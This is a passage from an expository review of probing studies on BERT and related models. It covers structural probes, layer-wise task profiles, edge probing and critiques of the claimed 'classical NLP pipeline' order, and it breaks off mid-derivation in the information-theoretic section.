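Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed a probe for the syntax tree of a whole sentence rather than for a property of one word, such as grammatical number. The probe relies on the distance between each pair of words in a dependency tree, which is the number of links on the path between them. In the blog post's example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away even though it stands right next to the verb. These distances are enough to rebuild the tree, because words at distance 1 are directly linked.

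Hidden states also lie at certain distances from each other, but they encode much more than syntax. The structural probe therefore multiplies them by a matrix $B$ first, which can discard whatever is irrelevant to the tree. For the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words at the same layer, the probe's squared distance is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

In other words, it subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by $B$, squares each entry and adds up the squares. Training looks for the $B$ that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the distances $d_T$ in the trees that linguists have drawn:

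$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

The outer sum runs over all training sentences $s$, and the inner one over all pairs of words in each sentence. Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating.

As an invented example, suppose the hidden states for "guard oiled them" have three entries each: (1, 0, 5) for "guard", (0, 0, 2) for "oiled" and (0, 1, 9) for "them". Let $B$ keep only the first two entries.

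| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| guard, oiled | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| oiled, them | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| guard, them | 2 | 18 | 2 |

The original distances don't resemble the tree, and the transformed ones match it exactly. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but left the reason open. The example suggests part of the reason. If every link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, squared distances add up along a path just as links do. Plain distances can't reproduce even a simple tree in which one word has three neighbours. The neighbours would have to be 1 away from the central word and 2 away from each other, which would put the central word exactly halfway between each pair, and no point can be halfway between all three pairs at once.

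To test the probe, Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each new sentence using the links with the smallest total distance, then counted how many of these links were in the linguists' tree. They also tested ELMo, a slightly older language model that isn't a transformer.

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
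| The same embeddings after an untrained random layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 |

The links have no direction, so a second probe of the same type predicted how deep each word lies in the tree. With layer 16 of BERT-large, it correctly identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences.

These results are impressive because one matrix has to serve all sentences. If a researcher could choose a new $B$ for each sentence, success would be almost guaranteed. BERT-base's hidden states have 768 entries, and in such a large space a linear map can generally move the vectors of a 20-word sentence to any positions, including those of a wrong tree. A single $B$ that works on new sentences means that BERT encodes trees in much the same way from one sentence to the next. Hewitt and Manning therefore call the distance "a global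 property of the space". The encoding also takes up little of that space, since accuracy stopped improving once $B$ mapped the vectors into 64 or 128 dimensions.

The claim is global, but the score is an average. At 82.5%, a typical 20-word sentence has about three of its 19 links wrong. The blog post shows trees for four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In all four, the probe keeps the subject close to the verb, as agreement requires, but it also attaches "the" to a verb, which no parser would do. A reader who wanted the structure of a particular sentence would have to check each link.

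### Ten tasks at twelve layers

Hewitt and Manning's best results for BERT came from layers a little past the middle. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) tested all twelve layers of BERT-base for a wider range of properties, using ten existing tasks in three groups. Most of their probes received only one vector per sentence, the hidden state of a marker token that BERT places at the start of its input.

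| Group | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 (%) | Best layer (%) | Layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | length of the sentence | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Surface | which of a set of words it contains | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Syntactic | depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Syntactic | sequence of its largest constituents | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
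| Syntactic | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Semantic | tense of the main clause | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Semantic | number of the subject | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Semantic | number of the object | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Semantic | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
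| Semantic | whether two coordinated clauses have swapped places | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information in its bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. The surface tasks do peak early. At layer 12, a probe predicts sentence length 21.4 points better from an untrained BERT than from the trained one. Training seems to replace this simple information with something else.

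The division between syntax and semantics is much less convincing. All three syntactic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic ones. Accuracy for tense varies by only half a point from layer 5 to layer 12, so its "best layer" means very little. It's also debatable whether subject number is semantic, since the first section of this report treated number as inflection. If it counted as grammar, the semantic group would lose one of its earliest peaks, but tense would still peak at the same layer as one of the syntactic tasks.

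A second experiment gives better evidence that some grammatical information needs more layers. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb of a sentence and trained probes to predict whether it was singular or plural from the hidden state at the verb's position. They sorted the results by the number of attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. "The keys to the cabinet are" has one attractor, "cabinet".

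| Layer | No attractors (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 63.1 | 43.7 | 36.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

Without attractors, the verb's number is easy to predict from layer 1 onwards, so the profile is nearly flat. With one attractor, the layer-1 probe is wrong more often than right, presumably because the misleading noun is closer to the verb than the subject is. Accuracy then rises 35 points by layer 8. A single profile for all sentences would obscure this gain on sentences like the one about the cabinet. If nine in ten sentences had no attractor and the rest had one, average accuracy would rise only from about 86% to about 94%.

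Jawahar and colleagues also examined a version of that sentence, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". They built a dependency tree from the weights of one attention head in layer 2, and the tree correctly linked "keys" to "are". This is compatible with the poor results for one attractor at low layers, because the example shows only that a low layer can connect the right two words in a particular case. It used one head and one sentence, and the researchers supplied the correct root of the tree, "are", in advance.

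Some syntactic information peaks in the middle layers, but some peaks earlier. Jawahar and colleagues grouped the vectors of short phrases by similarity, without training a probe, and found that the groups matched phrase types such as noun phrase and verb phrase best at layer 1. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.38 at layer 1 and fell below 0.2 in the upper layers.

### Edge probing

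The study that did most to establish the idea of a processing order used a method called edge probing. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *What do you learn from context?* to test very different linguistic levels with the same kind of probe. Every task becomes a question about one or two spans (stretches of neighbouring words). To test semantic roles in "The guard oiled them", for example, the researcher marks "oiled" and "them", and the probe has to predict that "them" is what gets oiled.

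The probe receives only the hidden states inside the marked spans, so anything it can use about the rest of the sentence must already be in those states. It condenses each span into one vector by a learned weighted average, joins the vectors if there are two, and passes the result through a small neural network that gives a probability for each possible label. The spans come from the linguists' annotation, so the probe only has to label the structure, which is easier than finding it.

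Five of the eight tasks match levels from the first section: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The other three are new:

- Entity labelling asks what kind of thing a name refers to, such as a person, a place or an organisation.
- Semantic proto-roles are finer properties of a participant in an event. In "Mary pushed John", one question is whether the pusher is aware of pushing.
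- Relation classification asks how two things in the sentence are connected. In "Mary is walking to work", "work" is Mary's destination.

The score for every task is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicted. Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared four models and found that context improved scores a great deal on syntactic tasks but much less on semantic ones. They also found that probes scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when they could mix all the layers of BERT or GPT instead of using only the top layer and the embeddings. This suggested that the most useful information was in the layers between, and the next study examined which ones.

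### Two ways to turn a profile into a layer number

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied the eight tasks to BERT layer by layer. The "pipeline" in the title refers to older software that processed text in separate steps, with a part-of-speech tagger first, then a parser, then programs for entities, semantic roles and coreference. Each step used the output of earlier ones. BERT's designers had not built in such steps, and the researchers asked whether training had produced something similar.

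Their first measurement gives the probe a mixture of all layers and records which ones it comes to rely on. For a task $\tau$ and a model with $L$ layers, the vector for word $i$ is

$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)}\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the word's hidden state after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the embedding, and $\gamma_\tau$ is an overall scale. The mixing weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets them together with the rest of the probe, and there is one set of weights per task, which is the same for all sentences. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

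$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

The second measurement asks how many layers a probe needs. Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained a series of probes in which $P_\tau^{(0)}$ could use only the embeddings, $P_\tau^{(1)}$ the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the whole model. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement that comes with adding it:

$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \mathrm{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

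With these gains, the expected layer from the first section can be written as a formula:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

Both are easy to work out for an invented model with three layers:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Score with all layers up to this one | 60 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
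| Gain | none | 20 | 5 | 5 |

$$\bar{E}_s = 0 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.4 = 2.0$$

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{1 \times 20 + 2 \times 5 + 3 \times 5}{20 + 5 + 5} = \frac{45}{30} = 1.5$$

Most of the improvement comes at layer 1, so the expected layer is low. But a probe that can use every layer gives the most weight to layer 3, perhaps because the information is clearest there, so the centre of gravity is higher.

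The expected layer leaves out what the probe can already label from the embeddings, which is the first 60 points in this example, and the 10 points that no layer supplies. Tenney, Das and Pavlick call it a "pseudo" expectation because an F1 score isn't an average over individual examples. It is still close enough to a true expectation that they describe it as roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, provided that some layer after the embeddings makes this possible.

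### The order in BERT

In the 24-layer BERT-large, Tenney, Das and Pavlick found the same broad order with both measurements: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base had the same general order, with each task at about the same relative position in the layers. This suggested that a network trained to fill in blanks had learned by itself the sequence of steps that engineers used to program by hand.

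It is less clear where each step takes place, because the two measurements point to different layers. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick think the early gains come from shortcuts, because many labels can be guessed from simple statistics, and that harder examples are resolved only in later layers. That fits the agreement results, where sentences without attractors were easy from the start. Their explanation also implies that the expected layer for a task depends heavily on how many easy examples the test set contains, and not only on BERT.

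For example, BERT-large resolved many entities in layer 1, so the task has a low expected layer, but a long tail of examples needed later layers. Some of these may require fine distinctions, such as whether a name refers to a city or to an organisation in it.

The semantic tasks were also much harder to locate in particular layers than the syntactic ones. Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured this by calculating how far the weights and gains departed from a uniform distribution, in which every layer counts equally. For syntactic tasks, the weights and gains were concentrated on a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the probes improved gradually across nearly the whole model. The researchers couldn't tell whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to locate in particular layers.

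A task has a centre of gravity even if its information isn't concentrated at particular layers. If the embeddings and all 24 layers of BERT-large had equal weights, the formula would give 12. This would look like a position in the middle of the model, later than any syntactic task whose weights were concentrated below layer 12. "Semantics comes later" can therefore mean that semantic information appears at higher layers, or that it's spread over all of them and its average is higher. The second claim is weaker and doesn't describe a pipeline. Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, later made the spread of the semantic tasks central to their statistical case against the finding.

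### Two sentences that were processed differently

Tenney, Das and Pavlick then looked at single sentences, which most probing studies don't do. They used a series of probes, each with access to more layers of BERT-base than the last, and recorded how the probability of each label changed for the same words. Most cases were uninteresting. For example, 89% of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0. The researchers therefore used a rule to find ambiguous sentences, in which at least two labels stayed uncertain on average across the layers.

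One of these begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". The text is about baseball, and "smoked" means "beat". The BERT models in the study convert all text to lower case, so capital letters can't help identify names. At first the probes labelled "toronto" as a place, the word's usual meaning, but the correct label is "organisation" because the sentence refers to the team. According to Tenney, Das and Pavlick's conference poster, by layer 2 or 3 the probes had settled on "toronto" as the thing that got smoked, and the entity label changed from place to organisation between layers 3 and 7. The classical pipeline identifies entities before semantic roles, but here the role was settled first.

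The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". "China Today" is a television network in this text, but the words also look like a country followed by a time. Probes on the early layers labelled "today" as a common noun, a date and an expression of time. The part of speech changed to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes did not begin to identify the network as the one doing the blacking out until layers 6 to 9.

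The sentence about Toronto directly contradicts the average order. In the sentence about China Today, the corrections follow the textbook order of part of speech, entity and role, but it still contradicts the idea that each step finishes before the next one starts. The probes had already assigned "today" a semantic role while its part of speech was still wrong, and both changed later.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that BERT uses higher-level information to correct lower-level decisions, so that identifying Toronto as what got smoked helps to label it as a team. This is plausible, but the timing alone can't establish it. The word "playoffs" might have changed the entity label without the semantic role. The curves also come from a separate probe at each step, so some of the movement may reflect differences between probes. They also warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't tell us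 how the model uses it. They write that BERT "often" departs from the usual order, but they chose these sentences for their ambiguity and don't report how many others behave the same way.

### Why the average can differ from every sentence

There is no contradiction between an orderly average and disorderly sentences. As the first section noted, the expected layer can be one that brings no improvement. In the invented three-layer model, this happens if a probe first finds the correct label at layer 1 in 50 of 100 sentences and at layer 3 in the other 50. The mean is layer 2, where the model resolves none of them. Very different patterns give the same mean:

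| Pattern | Resolved at layer 1 | At layer 2 | At layer 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| All alike | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Spread out | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2 |

A researcher who wanted to change the label by altering a hidden state could sensibly try layer 2 in the second pattern, but in the first pattern that layer would be too late for half of the sentences and too early for the rest. The centre of gravity has the same weakness. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, note that such a measure matches the peak of the weights only if the weights are distributed roughly normally, in a single symmetrical hump.

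The average order of two tasks can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the model resolves the semantic role at layer 2 in all ten sentences, and the entity type at layer 1 in eight of them and at layer 3 in the other two. The mean layer is 2 for roles and 1.4 for entities, so entities come first on average, but the role comes first in two of the ten sentences, as it did for Toronto.

In a deeper model, the average order can even be the reverse of the order in most sentences. If the entity type is always resolved at layer 3, and the role is resolved at layer 1 in seven sentences and at layer 10 in three, the mean layer for roles is 3.7. Entities then come first on average, although roles come first in seven of the ten sentences. A few late examples are enough to reverse the average order, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick found long tails of late examples in BERT. Researchers can't tell from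 the expected layers how common the pipeline order is. They would have to compare the two tasks within each sentence and count how often each comes first.

These examples also rely on the assumption that a label stays correct at later layers once a probe has found it. De Vries and colleagues checked this for parts of speech in Dutch, using a separate probe on each layer of a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words. The remaining 1,720 words included some whose labels went from right to wrong and back. In one sentence, the word "maar" ("but") is a conjunction, and the probes on the Dutch model labelled it correctly except at layers 4, 5 and 10, where they labelled it an adverb. On the multilingual model, the errors came at layers 3 to 7. The model doesn't resolve the part of speech of a word like this at any single layer, and averaging over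 more words won't change that.

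## Re-tests of the order found in BERT

The 2019 papers inferred a processing order in BERT mainly by inspecting tables and charts. Other researchers have since tested that order with statistics, different test sentences, models for other languages and new definitions of which layers a task belongs to. They often find a rough order again, but it changes with the measure and the data. Some critics doubt that probes can reveal such an order.

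### How well the tasks fit the order

Niu and colleagues started with the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues. They numbered the surface tasks 1, the syntactic tasks 2 and the semantic tasks 3, then tested whether tasks with higher numbers reach their best accuracy at higher layers. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of tasks:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{P_{\text{group}}\, P_{\text{layer}}}}$$

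Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the expected order, and $D$ is the number in the reverse order. $P_{\text{group}}$ is the number of pairs whose tasks come from different groups, and $P_{\text{layer}}$ is the number whose tasks peak at different layers. A value near 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

All 16 pairs of a surface task and a deeper task are in the expected order. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, 8 are in order, 3 are reversed and 4 are tied. The correlation for all ten tasks is therefore $(24 - 3)/\sqrt{31 \times 40} = 0.596$, but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. Niu and colleagues also gave each task its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. The two correlations then fell to 0.455 and 0.049.

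This is weak evidence for separate syntactic and semantic layers, but the result depends heavily on how the tasks are labelled. Niu and colleagues agree with one of their reviewers that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical. If these three tasks count as syntactic, the same formula gives 0.60 for the syntactic and semantic tasks. That leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to support a conclusion.

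### The case against the expected layer

For the eight tasks of Tenney, Das and Pavlick, Niu and colleagues calculated how closely several measures follow the order of the pipeline.

| Measure | Correlation with the pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains in a few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The centre of gravity barely follows the order, while the expected layer follows it closely. Niu and colleagues still reject the expected layer, partly because of the third measure, which Tenney, Das and Pavlick had used to compare how easily tasks can be located. Its negative correlation with the order means that the gains for later tasks are spread more evenly across layers.

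Gains spread evenly across the layers are enough to produce a high expected layer, just as even weights put the centre of gravity in the middle of the model. The expected layer therefore depends on both how late the gains come and how widely they are spread, and Niu and colleagues call it a "layer torque". With only eight tasks, the difference between 0.93 and 0.87 is not enough to tell which of the two explains the order. Niu and colleagues argue that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread most evenly.

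They also call any averaging of layer numbers a statistical fallacy, because the numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the layers but not the size of the steps between them. Suppose task A makes all its gains at layer 5, and task B makes half at layer 2 and half at layer 7. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so B comes first. But if each layer after the fifth did twice as much processing as an earlier one, layer 7 would belong at position 9. B's average would then be 5.5, and A would come first.

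This second argument goes too far. Layer numbers are also a count of processing steps, and an average number of steps is meaningful. It is misleading only when someone treats it as an amount of processing. If one task has completed a larger share of its gains than another by every layer, changing the spacing between layers can't reverse their order.

The argument from spread is stronger, but it doesn't refute everything in the 2019 paper. If a task's gains continue through most of the model, a probe does need more layers to do it well. The high correlation supports that claim about averages, but not the claim that BERT finishes processing syntax before it starts processing meaning. The largest gain came in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them.

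Niu and colleagues also point out that a probe given access to one more layer loses no information, so it should never do worse. Yet drops in performance are common and substantial. The gains from adding layers must therefore reflect both what BERT encodes and how well each probe generalises.

### A probe with separate weights for each sentence

Tenney, Das and Pavlick's mixing weights were the same for every sentence, so they could not show whether different sentences rely on different layers. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that sets new weights for each sentence. At each layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network reads the hidden states $H^{(\ell)}$ of all the tokens in turn and gives every token a weight:

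$$A^{\text{token},(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w^{\text{token}} \cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. GridLoc uses them to average the tokens into one vector per layer, $\hat{H}^{(\ell)}$. It then weights the layers in a similar way:

$$A^{\text{layer}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w^{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{H}\big), \qquad \tilde{H} = \sum_\ell A^{\text{layer},(\ell)}\, \hat{H}^{(\ell)}$$

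A classifier predicts the label from $\tilde{H}$. The weights should indicate which tokens and layers mattered for that sentence.

Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten tasks with 20 random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights, and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. The layers with the most weight had a correlation of 0.503 with the order of surface, syntax and semantics, but leaving out the surface tasks lowered it to 0.134. This agrees with their analysis of the original accuracies.

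The top layer also varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation was 2.36 layers for tense and 1.95 for detecting two swapped words, but only 0.58 for the depth of the syntax tree. The standard deviation was more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. These figures seem to provide the evidence about single sentences that the average profiles lack.

However, the variation between sentences depends on the random seed, which makes it harder to interpret. For the swapped words, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. BERT was identical in both runs, so the difference came from the probe. GridLoc therefore shows that a single set of weights hides a lot of variation, but not how much of that variation is in BERT. The weights from one run can't establish at which layer BERT processed a particular sentence.

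The weights on tokens were much more stable. For almost every sentence, GridLoc focused on the same token at all layers, and usually on a sensible one, such as the verb for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, or the conjunction for swapped clauses. The exception was tree depth, where the preferred layer depended on the part of speech, from an average of 3.2 for prepositions to 7.3 for nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT encodes parts of speech, since the training labels contained only tree depths. The result also means that information from one level of the pipeline was most useful at different layers for different words.

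### The distance between words

Even with a perfect probe, the choice of test sentences can change the order. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the expected-layer measurements on BERT-base for seven of the eight tasks, leaving out parts of speech. They sorted the examples by what they call context length. For a task about two spans of text, this is the distance from the start of the first span to the end of the second. For a task about one span, such as a name, it is the length of that span.

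For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations, the expected layer rose as they allowed longer distances. This can distort comparisons between tasks, as an invented example shows:

| | Expected layer for dependencies | Expected layer for entities |
|---|---|---|
| Short examples | 3 | 4 |
| Long examples | 6 | 7 |

Dependencies come first at either length. But suppose that 80% of the dependency examples are long and 80% of the entity examples are short. Treating the expected layer as an ordinary average then gives $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.4$ for dependencies and $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 7 = 4.6$ for entities, so entities seem to come first.

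Slobodkin and colleagues found this kind of reversal with real data. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length range. But when they compared only dependencies of length 9 or more with entities of length 3 to 5, the order reversed.

To make a fairer comparison, they gave both tasks the same mix of lengths. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, with $P(c \mid t_1)$ as the share of $t_1$'s examples that have length $c$, the adjusted difference is

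$$\sum_c \big(E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

In the invented example, this is $0.2 \times (4 - 3) + 0.8 \times (7 - 6) = 1$, so entities come one layer after dependencies. In the real data, the adjustment changed the difference between one pair of tasks by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times larger. For another pair, it removed 86% of the difference.

Choosing the mix of context lengths separately for each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, about 4% of the 5,040 possible. Context length therefore explains part of the order, but the tasks themselves also limit which rankings can occur.

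Length is also only a rough guide to how much context an example needs. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the entity is a single word, so its context length is as short as possible, but a model still has to use other words to work out that "toronto" is a team. Controlling for length therefore leaves other differences in difficulty, and Slobodkin and colleagues recommend testing for more of them.

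### Where information emerges

Kunz and Kuhlmann question the habit of placing a task at the layer with the best accuracy. In a pipeline built by engineers, the part-of-speech tagger belongs at the step that adds the tags, however long later steps keep them. So Kunz and Kuhlmann measure what each layer $i$ adds to the one before it:

$$G_i = \mathrm{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{i-1})$$

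The first probe receives the hidden states of both layers, so the information layer $i$ loses doesn't cancel out what it adds. A layer's share of the emerging information is its gain divided by the sum of all gains, with negative gains set to zero.

They compared two pairs of tasks. The first pair separates words used as their most frequent part of speech from words used as a rarer one, such as "book" as a verb. They expected the rarer uses to emerge later. The second pair involves finding the position of a word's parent (the word it depends on) and of its grandparent (the word its parent depends on). They expected grandparents to emerge later. The table gives averages for seven BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish.

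| Task | Layer with the best accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gains from layers 1–3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 75.7 |
| Rarer part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 76.5 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61.5 |

The first three of twelve layers supply most of the gains in all four tasks. In the German model, for instance, accuracy on rarer parts of speech is highest at layer 11, but the largest gain comes at layer 1. Parts of speech do not follow the expected order, because layer 1 contributes 35% of the gains for the rarer uses and 24% for the frequent ones. The shares for parents and grandparents fit the expected order on average, but no grouping of the early layers gave the same order in all seven models.

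Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that help the probes most may be surprisingly shallow. This is probably true for the average word, but the measure also favours early layers. Layer 1 is the first layer with any context, and once a probe labels a word correctly, later layers can't improve the result for that word. The harder examples may be too few to affect the average. In Jawahar and colleagues' agreement test, accuracy on sentences with one misleading noun was still much higher at layer 8 than at layer 5. The average gain at layer 1 can therefore be large even if such sentences need many more layers.

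### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries and colleagues tested four tasks on BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and on a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. They found roughly the same order as in English BERT, with parts of speech first, then entities, dependencies and coreference. The multilingual model's mixing weights always peaked at an earlier layer than the Dutch model's. The researchers suggest that the multilingual model has to start turning general representations back into specific words sooner because of its large vocabulary.

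The curves for parts of speech and dependencies hardly changed between collections of Wikipedia and news articles. This is reassuring after the results on context length, although the two collections used the same annotation scheme and may contain similar distances. The position of entities in the order is less certain, since Slobodkin and colleagues found that they came after dependencies in English once the lengths were matched.

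De Vries and colleagues also found that accuracy in labelling parts of speech changed differently across the layers for different word classes. Accuracy on closed classes such as pronouns, which rarely gain new members, levelled off around layer 6. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in the later layers. At layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 of the Dutch model, the probes labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun, although they labelled it correctly at earlier and later layers. The researchers suggest that the word's meaning resembles that of a proper noun.

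### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

A probe might score highly because of what it learned from its training data, not because of what the language model encodes. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence. "Keys" might always be labelled an adverb and "cabinet" a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

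The table shows part-of-speech results for two probes on ELMo, the older model from the structural-probe experiments. One probe is linear, and the other is a small network with one hidden layer.

| Hidden states | Linear: accuracy (%) | Linear: selectivity | Network: accuracy (%) | Network: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
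| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

At layer 1, the network probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it also gets 92.8% on the random labels. Its accuracy on the real labels is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The comparison of layers matters more for the processing order. The probe is more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read at layer 1, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech. If so, an early peak in a layer profile may come partly from how easily a probe can recognise the words.

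Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks penalise memorisation, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The random labels also remove ambiguity. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task. Hidden states also contain the identity of the word, which can help a probe predict the random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of dependency structure in two Pythia models at every stage of training, and gives this as the reason. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't mean that the models encode nothing about dependencies.

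Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes or layers on the same task. It can reveal a shortcut, but even a high value doesn't prove that a layer encodes grammar.

Researchers can also choose the type of probe on mathematical grounds. Two models can produce identical outputs with different internal coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that, under certain conditions, the final hidden states of two such models differ only by a linear transformation and a shift. A fair family of probes should give equivalent results for both models. If the family must also be simple, meaning that it has a fixed number of adjustable weights that combine linearly, it has to consist of all polynomials up to some degree.

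Linear probes are the first step in this hierarchy, and quadratic probes, which include the structural probe for syntax trees, are the second. On a token-agreement task, restricted quadratic probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. This is a reason to go beyond linear probes without allowing arbitrary networks. But the proof concerns the final layer, so it supports the same choice in the middle layers only by analogy.

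### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They define the information in a hidden state $R$ about a label $T$ as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and for English parts of speech $H(T)$ is 3.61. With the hidden states of multilingual BERT, the best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. With fastText vectors, which represent each word without its sentence, it left 0.39 bits. BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. Across eleven languages, BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five, and its largest advantage on dependency labels was 12%.

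Their theorem needs no experiment. Processing can't create information about the label, so BERT's output contains at most as much as the sentence $S$. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, so the output also contains at least as much:

$$I(T; S) \ge I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I\big(T; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T; S)$$

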